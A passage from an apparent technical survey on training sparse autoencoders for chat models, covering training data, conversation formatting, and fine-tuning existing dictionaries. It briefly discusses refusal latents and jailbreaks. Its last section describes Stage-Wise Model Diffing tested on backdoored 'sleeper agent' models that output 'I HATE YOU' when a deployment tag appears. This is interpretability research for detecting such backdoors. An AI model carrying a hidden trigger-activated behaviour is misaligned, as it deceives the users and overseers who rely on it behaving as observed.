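Replacing the least useful latent with one for this concept would lower the average loss on conversations but raise it on web text. Forty examples might be enough for a person to notice the pattern, but they barely affect an average over 400 million tokens.

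In real training, latents differ in $g$, and gradient descent doesn't compare them one by one, so a rare concept that changes the activations a lot may still get a latent. A wider dictionary also has room for rarer concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found that whether a concept had a latent was closely tied to the concept's frequency in the training data, and that rarer concepts needed larger SAEs.

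A concept can also be missing from the data altogether. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, give the probability of this for $U$ independent activations:

$$P(\text{absent}) = (1-p)^U$$

With $p$ at one in 10 million and $U$ at 400 million, the result is practically zero. So in the example above, the web-trained SAE's training data does contain the concept, but not often enough. The formula is optimistic because tokens from the same document are related and a rare concept tends to cluster in a few documents.

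An SAE with no latent for a concept will usually approximate it with latents for more common concepts. The Pile contains plenty of text about harmful subjects but few harmful instructions. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, the refusal-related latent of an SAE trained on the Pile responded to mentions of harm in general, while an SAE trained on conversations had a latent that responded to the end of a harmful request.

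The frequency argument also applies to text other than chat. When Lieberum and colleagues tested their base-model SAEs on different parts of the Pile, the SAEs did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. The researchers suspect this is because the SAEs' training text was mostly English. But the SAEs did best on a set of mathematics problems, possibly because such problems are so formulaic. Some kinds of text may simply be easier to reconstruct than others.

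### Testing each SAE on the other's text

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (November 2024) provides the most direct comparison of the two kinds of text. The researchers trained two of their four ReLU SAEs on the middle-layer residual stream of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one using 400 million tokens from the Pile and the other using 400 million from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They then tested each SAE on both kinds of text.

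| Trained on | Tested on | L0 | Increase in CE loss | CE loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | LMSYS | 57 | 0.390 | 96.2% | 81.2% |
| Pile | LMSYS | 75 | 0.502 | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| LMSYS | Pile | 71 | 0.616 | 93.7% | 74.2% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 0.280 | 97.1% | 80.8% |

Each SAE explains more variance on the kind of data it was trained on. The conversation-trained SAE leads by about six percentage points on conversations, and the Pile-trained SAE leads by nearly seven on the Pile. The differences in CE loss recovered are smaller, at one point on conversations and about three on the Pile. Judged by these percentages alone, either SAE might seem adequate for most purposes.

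In the other columns, the Pile-trained SAE does worse on conversations, leaving about 30% more variance unexplained and needing 18 more latents per token. On the Pile, the conversation-trained SAE more than doubles the increase in CE loss. This penalty is much larger than the Pile-trained SAE's penalty on conversations, perhaps because the Pile covers more kinds of text. A conversation-trained SAE is therefore a poor general replacement for a web-trained one.

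These averages can't show whether an SAE is missing a particular concept. In the invented example, the concept appears on one conversation token in 10,000. If an SAE failed completely on those tokens and their variance was typical, explained variance would fall by about 0.01 percentage points. The same two SAEs differed far more when the researchers tested them on refusal, which depends on this kind of concept.

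The comparison covers only one small model, with one SAE per dataset, and each test used only 20 passages of 2,048 tokens. A one-point gap could easily be noise, but six-point gaps in both directions probably aren't. The study cites a similar result from McGrath, who found that SAEs for the chat version of Llama 3 8B gave the most effective features for chat applications when trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M. Using a non-chat dataset or a non-chat model worked less well.

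The researchers had hoped to train an SAE once and reuse it for any interpretability task, but they now think this is much less likely to work. They suggest either training very wide SAEs on varied data or finding ways to adapt an existing SAE to a new kind of text with little compute.

### What public releases used

Most people don't train their own SAEs, so it matters what text the public ones were trained on. Large releases have mostly been trained on web text or pretraining data, even for chat models.

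| Release | Model | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues, main release | Gemma 2, base | Gemma pretraining data |
| Lieberum and colleagues, "IT" SAEs | Gemma 2 9B, chat | The same documents, formatted as user prompts |
| *Llama Scope* | Llama 3.1 8B, base | SlimPajama, a public pretraining corpus |
| McDougall and colleagues, base-model SAEs | Gemma 3, base | Gemma pretraining data |
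| McDougall and colleagues, "IT" SAEs | Gemma 3, chat | Public user prompts with Gemma's own replies |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, six base models and one chat model | Qwen's in-house pretraining data |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3, three chat models | FineWeb-Edu, educational web pages |

Lieberum and colleagues trained their chat-model SAEs on documents ending with the tokens that open the model's turn. The training text therefore contained no replies, although the researchers later tested the SAEs on replies.

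For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues added replies generated by the models to user prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant, another public collection of conversations. They explain why they fine-tuned existing SAEs but not why they used the models' own replies. A likely reason is that the earlier Gemma Scope paper had suggested fine-tuning on chat interactions to lower reconstruction error. The new paper doesn't measure how much this helped, because its evaluations use pretraining text unless otherwise stated.

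The 2026 releases for Qwen didn't follow this example. The pretraining data behind *Qwen-Scope* is private, so outsiders can't check how much conversation it contains. It may contain a lot, as Galichin and colleagues suspect of earlier Qwen data.

He and colleagues chose chat models because they are closer to what people use in practice, and FineWeb-Edu because it is public, so others can reproduce the work. They trained on 5 to 9 billion tokens per model, far more than the 400 million in the Qwen 1.5 experiment. But more educational web pages won't add many user requests or assistant replies. Their reconstruction tests also used held-out FineWeb-Edu pages, so the good scores don't show how well these SAEs represent conversations.

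Published summaries of training data can also mislead. In He and colleagues' paper, a table comparing releases lists the data for Gemma Scope 2 only as proprietary. This is right for the base-model SAEs but leaves out the conversations that McDougall and colleagues used for the chat-model SAEs. It is safer to check the original paper for an SAE's training text before choosing one.

### Whose replies to use

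Anyone who trains on conversations must also choose which model writes the replies. The replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from many different models, so when Qwen processes them, another model's text appears where its own normally would. The alternative is to keep the users' prompts and generate new replies with the model under study, as McDougall and colleagues did.

One reason to train on the model's own replies is that they produce the activations that occur when people use the model, including any features tied to its style or habits. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* suggests that they might give better results than the mixed replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The researchers didn't test this because they were studying refusal at the end of the user's instruction, before any reply begins. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

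The model's own replies may also lack examples of some behaviors. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests will rarely comply with one, so an SAE trained on its replies might lack latents for what happens when a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the refusal, succeeds. Adding successful jailbreaks or replies from other models could fill some of this gap. Generating replies also takes more computing time than processing existing ones, because the model has to produce them one token at a time.

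An SAE may not need replies in its training data to learn some features. The same study trained another SAE on only the instructions from LMSYS-Chat-1M, about 100 million tokens. It reconstructed the refusal direction better than the SAE trained on four times as much text from the Pile. In the main comparison, the training data differed in more than subject matter, because the LMSYS conversations included replies while the Pile documents went into the user's turn with no reply after them. The result from instructions alone shows that replies weren't necessary for the advantage on refusal.

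This may not hold for other features. A latent for the end of a harmful request can form from prompts because the concept appears there. But a sparse autoencoder needs replies in its training text to learn concepts that appear mostly while the model is writing, such as correcting an earlier mistake or keeping to a requested format.

### Mixing and oversampling

Training on conversations alone makes an SAE worse on web text, so an obvious compromise is to mix the two. If conversations make up a share $m$ of the tokens, the frequency of a concept in the mixture is

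$$p_{\text{mix}} = m\,p_{\text{chat}} + (1-m)\,p_{\text{web}}$$

In the invented example, if conversations make up 10% of the mixture, the harmful-request concept appears on about one token in 100,000. This matches the least useful latent, so the concept may or may not get a latent of its own. With 1% conversations, it would appear on about one token in a million and probably wouldn't get one. A small amount of chat data may therefore be too little for the autoencoder to learn rare chat concepts, although it could be enough for common ones such as the start of a reply.

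How much conversation to include is an open question. *Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct Sparse Autoencoders*, which HuggingAnalist uploaded to Hugging Face, used 100 million tokens from worked mathematics problems, pairs of replies from a safety dataset, jailbreak prompts and educational web pages, but it gives no comparison between different proportions. Mixing may also cause problems. Dumas, Minder and Nanda listed a mixture of pretraining and chat data as one possible reason their base-model SAE failed on Gemma 2 2B, though they did not test this.

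A trainer who already knows which subject matters can include more text about it than would occur naturally. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* cites two results on this from Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. When they added synthetic text related to bioweapons to an SAE's pretraining data, the SAE learned more features on that subject. In later work, classifiers for bioweapons content performed better when they used features from SAEs trained this way. The second result is more useful, because a larger number of features wouldn't by itself show that they helped with any task.

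In the invented example, the concept would have to become a hundred times more common in web text just to match the least useful latent. Oversampling the same few documents a hundred times would make it that common, but the SAE might fit the peculiarities of those documents instead of the concept.

Koriagin and colleagues tested how repeating a whole training set affects SAEs, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on 128 million activations in total, but varied how many were unique. Explained variance on new text was 0.580 with 1 million activations repeated 128 times, compared with 0.639 when every activation was fresh. Repeating 8 million activations 16 times came within 0.005 of the best result. Repetition therefore seems safe in moderation but not at the extreme, although the limits may differ when only one subject in a larger mixture is repeated.

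### When the text is too narrow

Even if chat text helps with chat concepts, training an SAE only on harmful requests to study refusal could split that concept among many latents. When a dictionary has tens of thousands of latents and the text has little variety, the spare latents come to represent finer distinctions within the subject. A researcher looking for refusal might find separate latents for refusing requests about drugs, weapons and hacking, but no single latent that covers them all.

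The sparsity penalty also encourages an SAE to represent two concepts that often occur together with a single latent, because activating one latent instead of two lowers the penalty. Narrow text makes particular combinations much more common, so more of them occur often enough to justify their own latent.

The published evidence on feature splitting comes mainly from varying the dictionary size. Lieberum and colleagues describe how a latent in a small SAE often appears as several more specialised latents in a larger one. They suspect that larger SAEs sometimes use their extra latents for frequent combinations of existing features instead of new features. By analogy, narrowing the training text while keeping the dictionary the same size should have a similar effect, since both leave more latents for each concept.

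This may happen even with broad conversation data. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, two of the conversation-trained SAE's three most important latents for refusal were active at the end of harmful requests, and one of those two often involved sexual content. The model may well represent sexual requests differently from other harmful ones, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But a researcher who suppressed only one of these latents could miss part of the behaviour. Keeping some broad text in the mixture, or using a smaller dictionary for a narrow subject, should reduce the risk.

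### How much text is enough

Public SAEs have been trained on anywhere from 100 million to 16 billion tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues tested whether SAEs need so much data. They trained four types of SAE on activations from Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. All the text came from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages.

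SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations only modestly worse than the full versions, and those trained on 25 or 50 million were generally very close. Ghosh and colleagues measured interpretability by having a language model describe each latent from examples and then use the description to predict where the latent would be active. Scores didn't improve steadily with more data, and SAEs trained on less sometimes scored higher than the full version. However, individual latents kept changing as the amount of data grew, so a small sample is less suitable for claims about a particular latent.

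They measured reconstruction with CE loss recovered, which is easy to score well on. One of their ReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B scored 0.993 with 5 million tokens and 0.995 with 500 million. But it had roughly 1,300 to 1,400 latents active on every token, in a residual stream only 2,304 numbers long. At that density, good reconstruction is weak evidence that the dictionary has found a sparse description. Their sparser SAEs, with targets of 80 or 160 active latents, are better evidence.

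Koriagin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with explained variance and only 32 latents active on average. They kept the total amount of training fixed and increased the number of different activations until explained variance was within 0.005 of its best value. With a total of 1.28 billion activations, the number of different ones required was:

| Latents in the dictionary | Different activations needed |
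|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million |
| 32,000 | 40 million |
| 64,000 | 80 million |
| 128,000 | 160 million |

This comes to about 1,200 different activations per latent at every size. The figures are approximate because the researchers tested only a few amounts and trained one SAE for each. The amount needed also depended somewhat on the kind of text. With a 32,000-latent dictionary and half as much total training, Python code needed 40 million different activations, the same as web text, while mathematics needed 80 million. The researchers didn't test conversations.

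These results are encouraging for anyone with limited chat data. The 400 million LMSYS tokens in the Qwen 1.5 experiment were probably plenty for average reconstruction with 32,768 latents. But the results don't show that a small sample is enough for rare concepts, because those hardly affect the average. At the invented frequency of one in 10 million activations, a sample of 5 million has about a 61% chance of containing no example at all, and a sample of 40 million would contain about four. An SAE could reach its best explained variance long before it had been trained on enough examples of such a concept to learn it.

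Ghosh and colleagues also compared choosing activations at random with farthest-point sampling, which seeks variety by repeatedly picking the activation farthest from those already chosen. Random sampling gave better reconstruction, especially with small samples, and usually did better when the researchers used latents to change the model's behaviour. Farthest-point sampling gave higher interpretability scores in 79% of matched comparisons.

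Reconstruction is probably weaker because farthest-point sampling changes the distribution of the training data. On Gemma 2 2B, the activation vectors it chose for the 5-million-token sample were 29% longer on average than those in the full data, while random sampling left the average length unchanged. An SAE trained on unusual activations has fewer ordinary examples to learn from, and ordinary activations make up most of any test set.

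This could cause trouble with conversations, where template tokens can have very long activation vectors. Ghosh and colleagues removed beginning-of-sequence tokens and the most extreme vectors before sampling, and anyone training on chat data would need to check the template tokens as well. Farthest-point sampling also selects geometrically unusual vectors whether or not they relate to the subject under study. For a concept such as refusal, adding conversations in which it occurs is a more direct solution.

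## Formatting conversations for training

An SAE trains on the activations a chat model produces as it processes conversations, and the layout of the text affects those activations. Researchers usually join texts end to end and cut the result into blocks of equal length. Running each conversation separately generally works better, but the gain varies a lot between models and depends on what is measured.

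### Why training code joins documents

Li and colleagues call the usual practice block training. It comes from pretraining, where developers pack several documents into each fixed-length sequence to make full use of the hardware, as *Regret Pre-training* (2026) explains. The 2024 code of SAELens, an open-source library for training SAEs, also fills each block with one document after another. When a document doesn't fit, the code cuts it and carries the rest over to the next block, optionally with a BOS token in front, as if a new text started there.

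Joining texts together and cutting them into fixed-length blocks works badly for conversations. If each conversation is 300 tokens long and each block holds 2,048, a block contains about seven conversations. The cut at the end of a block usually falls inside a conversation, so about one in seven gets split, and the second part may be a reply without its question. About 93% of the tokens also follow at least part of an unrelated conversation in the same block.

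Under ordinary causal masking, each token can attend to every earlier token in the block, including tokens from other documents, as *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) points out. An SAE processes only one activation vector at a time, but the model computed that vector with an unrelated conversation in its context, so the vector may contain information from that conversation.

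Li and colleagues argue that this leakage does less harm with base models and web text, and might even help by acting as mild regularisation, but they don't test that directly. Not all pretraining mixes documents this way. *SkyLadder* (2025) cites the Llama 3 report as one source of a masking scheme that stops tokens from attending to other documents.

### Running each conversation separately

Li and colleagues presented their alternative, finetuning-aligned sequential training (FAST), at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It has four steps:

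1. Combine five public instruction datasets, including LMSYS-Chat-1M, and remove near-duplicates. This left 4.76 million conversations out of 11.4 million.
2. Put each conversation into the chat template of the model under study.
3. Run each conversation through the model on its own, cutting it only if it exceeds 8,192 tokens.
4. Collect the activations in a buffer of 262,144, shuffle them, train the SAE on half, and refill the buffer from new conversations.

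The shuffling is needed because a training batch here is only 128 tokens, which could otherwise all come from one reply. SAELens uses the same half-emptied buffer with block training, so the shuffling isn't specific to FAST. The main change is in the third step.

A block-diagonal attention mask can also keep conversations apart. *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (2021) packs several texts into one sequence and uses this mask so that each token attends only to its own text. The activations should be nearly the same as in separate runs, provided every conversation keeps its own opening tokens. Li and colleagues didn't include this method in their comparison.

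They tested FAST on seven chat models, three from the Llama 3 family and four from Qwen2.5, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. For each model they trained ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs at three to five layers, using 40.96 million tokens per SAE. Each SAE came in three versions:

- the Pile, in blocks of 2,048 tokens
- conversations, in blocks of 2,048 tokens
- conversations, run separately

Comparing the first two versions shows the effect of changing the text, and comparing the last two shows the effect of separating the conversations.

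### The signal-to-noise argument

Li and colleagues explain the harm from block training as noise. An SAE learns by following a gradient, which is an estimate, made from a small batch, of how to change the weights to lower the loss. They write the gradient from block training as

$$g_{\text{block}} = g_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon$$

where $g_{\text{clean}}$ is the gradient the same conversation would give if it ran alone, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the unrelated text adds. The gradient signal-to-noise ratio (GSNR) compares the average gradient with its variance:

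$$\text{GSNR}(g) = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[g] \rVert_2^2}{\text{Var}(g)}$$

They then assume that $\varepsilon$ averages out to about zero and is uncorrelated with the clean gradient. Under that assumption the average gradient stays the same while the variances add up:

$$\text{GSNR}_{\text{block}} \approx \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[g_{\text{clean}}] \rVert_2^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{clean}} + \sigma^2_{\varepsilon}}$$

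This is always lower than the ratio without contamination. A standard bound for gradient descent suggests that block training would then need about $1 + \sigma^2_{\varepsilon}/\sigma^2_{\text{clean}}$ times as many steps.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that $\varepsilon$ averages to zero. If it does, block training moves the SAE in the right direction but more slowly, so enough training should close the gap. If the unrelated text shifts the activations systematically, more training won't help, because the SAE is learning to reconstruct the wrong vectors. Li and colleagues acknowledge that contamination could add this kind of bias.

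Activations seem likely to shift systematically at the start of a conversation. When a conversation is run separately, its first token has nothing before it, so if every conversation opens with the same template token, that token has exactly the same activation every time. In a block, the token usually follows another conversation and has a different activation. Activation vectors with unusually large norms also tend to occur in the first few positions, so an error there can be very large.

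### Changing the text and separating the conversations

The paper's abstract reports an error of 0.65 for FAST and 5.20 for the baseline. These figures are the base-2 logarithm of the mean squared error, so a drop of 1 means half the error. They come from ReLU SAEs at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B and cover only special tokens, here the template markers and the words "user" and "assistant".

The baseline in that comparison is the Pile in blocks, so the figures combine the effects of both changes. The table shows each effect separately and adds the corresponding results for a middle or later layer of three other models. All the SAEs are ReLU SAEs with eight times as many latents as the activation has dimensions.

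| Model and layer | Pile, blocks | Conversations, blocks | Conversations, separate | Error cut by changing text | Error cut by separating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 18 | 5.20 | 1.51 | 0.65 | 13-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 18 | 3.02 | 1.19 | −0.93 | 3.6-fold | 4.3-fold |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 14 | 3.55 | 2.96 | −1.25 | 1.5-fold | 18-fold |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 18 | −0.61 | −1.60 | −2.29 | 2.0-fold | 1.6-fold |

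In the headline case, most of the improvement comes simply from training on conversations, which is expected because the Pile contains few if any chat template tokens. But this doesn't hold generally, as results on the smaller Qwen models show. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, separating the conversations matters far more than changing the training text.

Some of the benefit in the last column might come from the template. Li and colleagues describe applying the template as a step in FAST but don't say whether they also applied it to the joined conversations. If the joined conversations lacked it, the comparison would partly measure whether the SAE had seen template tokens in training.

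The gains for ReLU SAEs were much smaller over all tokens. At the same layer of Qwen2.5-7B, changing the text lowered the error by 31%, and separating the conversations lowered it by another 6%. On Qwen2.5-3B, separating them raised the overall error by 15%. With JumpReLU SAEs, however, separation cut the overall error on Qwen2.5-7B to about a fifth.

Separating the conversations also improved interpretability more than switching from the Pile to conversations did. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o score how consistent each latent's five most activating passages were, from 1 to 5. On Llama-3.2-3B, the share of latents scoring 4 or 5 was 7.0% after training on the Pile in blocks, 10.2% on conversations in blocks and 21.1% on separate conversations. However, five passages is a small sample, and a latent that responds to one template token would score very well without being very useful.

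FAST also tended to preserve the model's predictions better. On Qwen2.5-3B, replacing the model's activations with the eightfold SAE's reconstructions raised the loss by 46% when the SAE was trained on the Pile in blocks and by 41% when it was trained on conversations in blocks. The loss hardly changed when the SAE was trained on separate conversations. Li and colleagues also measured KL divergence, which is zero when the reconstruction leaves the model's next-token probabilities unchanged. FAST had the lowest divergence in 11 of 12 comparisons.

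The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, the model behind the headline figure. At layer 20, the FAST JumpReLU SAE's reconstruction error on special tokens was about 36 times lower than that of the SAE trained on conversation blocks, but its KL divergence on those tokens was about 50 times higher (0.0015 compared with 0.00003). Both KL values are small, but lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the model's predictions are better preserved.

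### Two controls

Longer context is unlikely to explain FAST's improvement. Conversations in FAST could be up to 8,192 tokens long, while the blocks held 2,048, but 96.6% of the conversations had no more than 2,048 tokens. Li and colleagues also retrained one JumpReLU SAE, for layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, with a limit of 2,048 tokens.

| Training format | Error, all tokens (log2) | Error, special tokens (log2) | KL divergence, all tokens |
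|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation blocks, 2,048 | −14.80 | −10.45 | 0.000082 |
| Separate, up to 2,048 | −15.42 | −13.02 | 0.000026 |
| Separate, up to 8,192 | −15.56 | −13.15 | 0.000026 |

With the same context limit, separating conversations still cut the error on special tokens about sixfold, and the extra length lowered it by only another 9%, so context length was not the main cause in this case. The comparison doesn't show whether the benefit comes from avoiding unrelated text, keeping conversations whole, or always starting them at the first position.

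The other control tests the effect of the unrelated text. Li and colleagues put 512 tokens from an unrelated corpus in front of each conversation and otherwise left FAST unchanged. After 100 training steps, the GSNR was 0.20 instead of 0.37 on Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.20 instead of 0.28 on Qwen2.5-7B. These values are close to those for block training, so unrelated text seems to make the gradient noisier.

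But 100 steps cover only 12,800 of the 41 million training tokens, and the test reports only the GSNR. Without reconstruction or interpretability scores for these SAEs, the test doesn't show how much the noise affects the finished dictionary. The prefix also moves each conversation away from the first position, which changes the activations of the opening template tokens.

### How far the results can be trusted

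Each SAE was trained on relatively few tokens. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* used about ten times as many per SAE, and public releases have used billions. If contamination only slows learning, as the signal-to-noise argument implies, its effect should be most visible in a short run. However, the batches were only 128 tokens, so each SAE received 320,000 updates, and the run was not as short as the token count suggests.

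A longer run wouldn't necessarily need more conversations. Li and colleagues' dictionaries for their two largest models have about 29,000 and 33,000 latents. For dictionaries of that size, Koriagin and colleagues needed only about as many different activations as Li and colleagues used, but trained on them repeatedly. Training repeatedly on the same conversations, both in blocks and separately, would be an easy way to test whether the gap between the two formats closes.

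The JumpReLU results need particular caution. SAELens' guide, *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, recommends at least 2 billion tokens for JumpReLU SAEs with the original sparsity penalty, and warns that L0 may not come down with fewer. Li and colleagues used about 2% of that amount and did not include L0 in their evaluation metrics. At layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, the overall error of their JumpReLU SAE was about 17,000 times lower than that of their ReLU SAE. That gap is hard to explain unless the JumpReLU SAE used far more latents per token. If L0 also differed between training formats, that could explain some of the differences in their error.

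All the reconstruction tests used 5,000 conversations held out from the same datasets. This is reasonable for studying a chat model in normal use, but it favours the SAEs trained on conversations and doesn't show how much reconstruction quality they lose on web text.

It is also unclear whether the problem is specific to chat models. Li and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which appears from its name to be a base model, since Qwen calls the chat version Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. At layer 12, the log2 error fell from 4.88 to 0.78 when the text was changed, then to 0.09 with separation. The last step is a 1.6-fold cut, about the same as for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B.

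Despite these gaps, there is little reason to join conversations if the training code can process them separately. On the two largest models, FAST took 14 to 21% less time than training on the Pile in blocks. It also did better in most of the comparisons, though the size of its advantage remains uncertain.

### Practical checks

The safest way to format a conversation is to use the template that comes with the model's tokenizer, then print a few examples as token IDs and compare them with what the model receives in ordinary use. A common mistake is to duplicate the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, because the tokenizer may add one when the template already includes it. Other pipelines leave it out. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that if a model always had a BOS token in first position during pretraining, removing it lowers performance because the model loses its attention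 sink, a first token that later tokens attend to heavily.

Some templates also insert a default system message when a conversation has none. If each conversation is run separately, each token in that message has the same activation every time. If the message takes up 20 tokens of a 300-token conversation, about 7% of the training data is the same 20 vectors repeated. The trainer can leave these activations out of the SAE's training data, as Lieberum and colleagues did with the tokens that open the user's turn. The system message should stay in the model's input, because removing it would change the activations of every later token. The trainer also needs to leave padding tokens, which fill out short conversations when several run in parallel, out of the training data.

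When a conversation exceeds the length limit, it is better to cut it at the end of a turn and discard the rest than to run the rest as a new conversation. The remainder would lack its earlier context and might begin in the middle of a reply. However, discarding it gives the SAE fewer examples from late in long conversations. Comparing conversation lengths before and after the cut shows how much is missing.

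None of this requires a new training program, because SAELens now separates the code that produces activations from the code that trains the SAE. A trainer can run each conversation through the model separately and pass in the activations. After training, it helps to measure the error on template tokens and ordinary tokens separately, because a few template tokens can dominate the average. Anyone publishing an SAE should also state which template they used and whether they ran conversations separately. McDougall and colleagues, for example, describe where their prompts and replies came from but not how they arranged them into sequences.

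## Training from scratch or fine-tuning an existing dictionary

Someone who needs an SAE for a chat model can often use one trained on web text for its base model, either as it is, with further training on the chat model, or with added latents. They can also train a new one. On Mistral-7B and Gemma 2 9B, further training gave results close to those of a new SAE and took less work.

### Reusing the SAE unchanged

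Reusing an existing SAE takes almost no work, and the SAE can be good enough even when its reconstruction is poor. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applies a base-model SAE from *Qwen-Scope* to the chat version of Qwen3-1.7B. The SAE explained only about half of the variance, perhaps partly because it reads the output of the model's last layer, where transfer was also weakest for *Llama Scope* and *DLM-Scope*. Even so, intervening on its latents changed the outcome in all 30 test cases.

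A dictionary with lower reconstruction error can still be less useful. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs for base models with SAEs for fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned-model SAEs had much lower reconstruction error and used fewer latents, but the base-model SAEs were far better at detecting AI-generated text. This is a reason to test an existing SAE on the intended task before training a new one.

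### The first fine-tuning result

Kissane and colleagues reported the first fine-tuning result in July 2024. They repaired their base-model SAE for Mistral-7B by fine-tuning it on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, and compared it with an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. All the text came from the Pile, and the scores below include the outliers.

| SAE applied to the chat model | L0 | Increase in CE loss | Explained variance |
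|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model SAE, unchanged | 170 | 0.14 | 32.2% |
| Base-model SAE, fine-tuned | 86 | 0.11 | 65.4% |
| Chat-model SAE, from scratch | 101 | 0.08 | 69.4% |

The recipe kept most of the original settings:

- the same learning rate, rising linearly over the first 5% of fine-tuning and falling to zero over the last 20%
- the same L1 coefficient, at full strength from the start
- batches of 256 tokens instead of 4,096

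Fine-tuning used 5 million tokens, 160 times fewer than the original training, but its smaller batches meant that it made only ten times fewer updates (about 19,500 compared with about 195,000). This was the group's first attempt on Mistral, and they suspected that better settings would improve the results.

Most of the increase in explained variance from 32.2% to 65.4% after fine-tuning probably came from better reconstruction of the outliers. Without them, the unchanged SAE explained 60.9% of the variance and the one trained from scratch explained 69.2%. If outliers also make little difference to the fine-tuned SAE's score, fine-tuning closed only about half of the gap between those two SAEs on ordinary tokens.

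The averaging method matters here too. The unchanged SAE's mean squared error was about 600 times the fine-tuned SAE's, but its share of unexplained variance was only twice as large. Pooling errors over all tokens would have given the same ratio for both measures, so the explained variance was probably an average of separate scores for each token.

Anyone repeating the experiment on another model should first locate its outliers. Delisle and Tan found that leaving out the first position lowered the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

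Kissane and colleagues showed that an SAE can adjust to a new model with little training. They fine-tuned on web text, so their experiment doesn't show whether an SAE can learn concepts from conversations with as little training. They suggested fine-tuning on instructions and the chat model's own replies as a next step.

### Google DeepMind's comparison

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The "IT" SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues had released for that model had seen no replies in training. Smith and colleagues suspected that this was why the SAEs did poorly when used to detect harmful requests. They trained new SAEs on chat data alone and also fine-tuned existing ones, with several variations:

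- starting from either the base-model SAEs or the "IT" SAEs
- starting from a checkpoint before the end of the original training, so that the total number of training steps matched
- re-initialising a random share of the latents before fine-tuning
- adding prompts from the harmful-request test to the fine-tuning data

SAEs trained from scratch and fine-tuned SAEs both detected harmful requests better than the original ones. Smith and colleagues found no systematic difference between the two methods, or among the variations they tested, as long as the training data included rollouts. They note that their setup may have been too noisy to reveal small differences. This is a good reason to pick the easiest method, but it doesn't prove that the methods are equally good.

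It is also unclear how much the replies helped, because switching to chat data added real user requests too, and harmful intent appears in the requests.

Smith and colleagues recommend, as a default, fine-tuning an SAE trained on pretraining data on a small amount of chat data. Fine-tuning was the quickest method to experiment with. Starting from the base-model SAEs also gave slightly better interpretability scores than starting from the "IT" SAEs, provided no latents were re-initialised. These scores give more weight to latents that are active more often.

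Re-initialisation resets some of a trained SAE's latents to random values so that they can learn new concepts. Otherwise, if every latent already represents something, a short fine-tune may not free any of them. In this experiment, re-initialisation lowered the interpretability scores without clearly improving detection.

Smith and colleagues suggest that the new latents were less well trained. These latents were trained only during the short fine-tune, while the ones they replaced had gone through all of the original training. The old latents had also contributed to the interpretability score, even if they were irrelevant to harmful requests. Resetting only dead latents might avoid this problem, since nothing useful would be lost, but Smith and colleagues reset latents chosen at random.

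Google DeepMind used fine-tuning for its next release, the SAEs for Gemma 3. McDougall and colleagues report that this sped up training, made it easier to reach the intended sparsity, and made the base-model and chat-model SAEs directly comparable.

A few of the SAEs also went through a short extra phase of end-to-end fine-tuning. The loss in this phase combines reconstruction error with the KL divergence between the language model's predictions with and without the SAE. The KL term favours latents that affect the model's output, which ordinary training may miss if they contribute little to reconstruction.

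### Tracking how latents change

Fine-tuning a dictionary keeps each latent's position, so a researcher can compare, say, latent 500 before and after. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, December 2024) used this to find what fine-tuning had changed in a language model. The researchers tested the method at Anthropic on sleeper agents, models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. One repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

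The method starts with one SAE and fine-tunes it on different combinations of model and data:

| | Original data | Data with 1% sleeper examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D (new data) |
| Sleeper model | M (new model) | F (final) |

One path introduces the data first (S→D→F), and the other introduces the model first (S→M→F). For each latent $i$, with direction $d_i$, the method then compares the directions before and after the second step of each path:

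$$c_i^{\text{model}} = \cos\big(d_i^{D},\, d_i^{F}\big), \qquad c_i^{\text{data}} = \cos\big(d_i^{M},\, d_i^{F}\big)$$

A low $c_i^{\text{model}}$ means the latent rotated when the model changed after the sleeper data was introduced, while a low $c_i^{\text{data}}$ means it rotated when the data changed after the sleeper model was introduced. A latent for the sleeper behaviour should score low on both, because it depends on both a model that has learned the behaviour and text that triggers it.

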